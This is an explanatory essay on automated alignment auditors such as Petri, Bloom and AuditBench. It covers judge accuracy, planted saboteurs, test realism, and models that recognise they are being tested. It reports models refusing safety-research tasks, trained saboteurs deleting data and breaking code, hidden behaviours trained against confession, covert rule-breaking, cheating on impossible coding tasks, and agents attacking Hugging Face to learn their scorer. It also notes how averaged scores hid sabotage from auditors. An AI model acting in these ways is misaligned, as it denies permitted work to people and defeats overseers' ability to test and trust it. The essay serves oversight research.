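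The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar difficulty when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Claude models often refused the work openly. Sometimes they objected to making another model less inclined to preserve itself, and sometimes they said that humans should approve changes to a model's training. A regulator might count the first kind of refusal as a fault and the second as good sense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help format some text for the study because the research involved deception.

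Model judges nevertheless agree with people fairly well. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 Bloom transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the transcripts exactly as the researchers did. With so few transcripts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying Claude models' mistakes, which probably helped Opus.

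Two studies that used neither tool measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a panel of model judges had kappas of 0.71 and 0.81 with two human annotators, whose kappa with each other was 0.68. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.87 on 320 answers. Its figures imply that the judge caught 40 of 47 bad answers and wrongly flagged three of 273 good ones.

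A judge that accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts were bad, it would catch about 85 of them and flag about 1,100 good ones, so 93% of its flags would be wrong. This may be why AISI's human reviewers rejected every sabotage flag they checked. Souly and colleagues say that in most of those cases the model had a reasonable justification for an imperfect choice.

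The same judge can also miss much more in harder cases. For *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, a person checked another 80 answers, including some near the threshold. All 14 of the judge's flags were right, but it missed 20 other bad answers, so its detection rate was 41%, compared with 85% in the main sample. Ratings also depend on the judge. Anthropic found that GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did, which fits the earlier evidence that related models share errors.

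### Planted misbehaviour

Engineers can test an auditor by planting faults, as they can with a driving tester. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to behave in ten peculiar ways, such as flattering users or defending the moral worth of objects. Bloom distinguished nine of the altered models from the ordinary ones. It failed on self-promotion because the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. But each test began with a description of the behaviour to look for, so the result gives little evidence of whether Bloom would find faults that nobody suspects.

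Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to study the results and classified all five correctly. Coin tosses would do that one time in 32. However, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a detection rate as low as 29%, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

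The automated auditor's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had usually spotted the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging the scores hid it. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average rises only from 2 to 2.08. The human succeeded mainly by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A regulator that received only an average would have missed two models that sometimes wrote that they intended to commit sabotage.

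*AuditBench* (2026) offers a larger set of planted faults, with 56 models that have hidden behaviours, many of them also trained not to confess. An AI investigator found behaviours learned from invented documents more easily than those learned from demonstrations. Further training against confession made the behaviours harder to find. An auditor's detection rate therefore depends on how the fault was planted, and there is no good way yet to tell which method produces faults most like those that arise by accident.

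### No brakes to measure

Engineers can correct a simulator's braking by measuring a real car's stopping distance. Researchers have no such measurement for an email from a fictional manager when they test an AI agent, so they can only ask how closely the test resembles real use.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave a model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked it which was the audit. The model mistook standard Petri audits for real use in 4.6% of comparisons, and in 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real instructions, tool descriptions and code. If the model could not tell the two apart, the rate would be 50%.

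This is a much weaker check than a braking test. It depends on which real transcripts the researchers choose, and they had only 25 or 30 in each of their two sets. The judge also found genuine conversations less realistic when they contained harmful requests. Making individual messages realistic doesn't guarantee a realistic audit, either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose individual messages were hard to distinguish from real ones, but using it did not make long audits more realistic.

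Agents do have one advantage over cars, because a test can run them on the same software they use at work, whereas a car's camera needs a simulated street. Dish, a 2026 add-on for Petri, runs the tested model in its real agent software, with its real instructions and tool definitions. According to Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now develops Petri, this leaves fewer invented details for the model to detect.

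### No natural frequencies

Importance sampling can turn crashes in deliberately hard driving tests into an accident rate because researchers can measure how often cars cut in on real roads. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often an AI adviser finds a memo about its own replacement, so the same method can't turn failures in that kind of test into a real-world failure rate.

Without such frequencies, a model's score depends on the mix of tests. If a model deceived the user in five of Petri's 111 original scenarios, its rate would be 4.5%. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. If none of them gave the model a reason to deceive anyone, the rate would fall to 2.8% with no change in the model. Anthropic calls this mix largely arbitrary and advises readers to compare models instead of relying on absolute scores.

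Comparing models is safer, as it is with two versions of a driving system, but the rankings can also change. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when they were supposed to judge neutrally. Bloom reproduced the ranking from an earlier Anthropic test. When the researchers changed how much reasoning the evaluating model did, Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased, but the order of the other three changed.

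Developers could use their usage records, with suitable privacy protection, to estimate how often different situations arise in ordinary work. For example, they could count how often agents delete files and weight tests of file deletion accordingly. This would not help with situations that have not happened yet, which worry safety researchers most.

If an agent committed no sabotage in 2,100 representative tests, the 95% upper limit on its sabotage rate would be about one in 700, by the same arithmetic as for road miles. If the agent then carried out a million tasks a day, it could still sabotage about 1,400 of them.

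### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but a language model may detect a test without being programmed to. The clues might be that Petri's simulated users ask nearly six times as many questions per message as real people, or that a supposedly live message carries an old date.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported evidence that a model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out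 that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

In Souly and colleagues' sabotage tests, AISI measured how often models raised the possibility themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so that zero is weak evidence. Any model with a low figure may also have considered the possibility without mentioning it.

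Souly and colleagues distinguish two kinds of clues that a model is being tested: those in the environment, such as implausible tools, and those in the task. They rebuilt the environment to resemble a real coding assistant and used it to run ordinary tasks from AISI's records. Even the best model could tell these tests from real use 62% of the time, barely better than guessing. The models still recognised the sabotage tests, often because the stakes were unusually high, which a more realistic environment won't change.

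Anthropic tried to remove clues that a model was being tested while keeping the parts of each task that the test depended on. It rewrote its instructions and added a model that rejects unrealistic moves by the auditor. Claude models then said they were in a test less often, with a median drop of 47.3%. But some models missed the opportunities for misbehaviour because these now appeared later and among duller material. A model can therefore look safer in a more realistic test simply because the test reveals less, just as a driver can in a test where the dangerous car never gets close.

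Recognizing a test doesn't always change how a model behaves. When Kissane and colleagues made their coding audits more realistic, Sonnet 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks about as often as before. But the audits still looked like tests in two-thirds of comparisons, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave if it were convinced the work was real.

### When a test causes harm

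Unlike a simulated collision, a test of an agent with working tools can cause real harm outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and judged in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Besides harming an outside company, this behaviour undermines the test, because a score means little if the system being tested can find out how to earn it.

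Tools like Petri and Bloom mostly avoid this danger because the auditor invents the results of the agent's actions, so an agent that tries to delete a database does no real damage. But this also means that Bloom can't capture behaviour that depends on real consequences, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Testers who want more realism have to supply working tools, which makes containment more important. They could sensibly start with invented tools, then move to a sealed copy of the working environment, with someone outside the test able to stop it. London and Danks proposed a similar progression for cars.

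### What public bodies do with these tools

No public body appears to use an automated auditor to decide whether a company may release a model. UK AISI comes closest to being a regulator with its own automated auditor. Its study of four models included an early version of Opus 4.5, which it examined before release in collaboration with Anthropic. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports no sabotage by the three Claude models, and Souly and colleagues found none by GPT-5. AISI doesn't pass or fail the models. It calls the results encouraging initial evidence, but warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success.

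Developers still make the formal decisions about release. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it transferred the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic says the move will help others see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the tool as a collaboration with AISI's Red Team. So a government body is helping build an open tester for AI models, which is closer to what Townsend wanted than anything in the UN or EU rules for cars. However, Petri's auditor and judge are still usually commercial models, so a regulator should choose them from a company other than the one it is testing.

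Meanwhile, such bodies can use automated auditors to find examples of bad behaviour for people to read and try to reproduce. They can run the same scenarios on an old and a new version of a model and investigate whatever gets worse. They can also keep some scenarios private, since Gupta and colleagues warn that models may recognise tests more easily if the tests end up in training data. Human reviewers should read the highest-scoring transcripts, as the researcher in the sabotage experiment did, along with a random sample of those the judge passed. None of this requires an agreed rate of misbehaviour, and a single confirmed case of sabotage can justify delaying a release.
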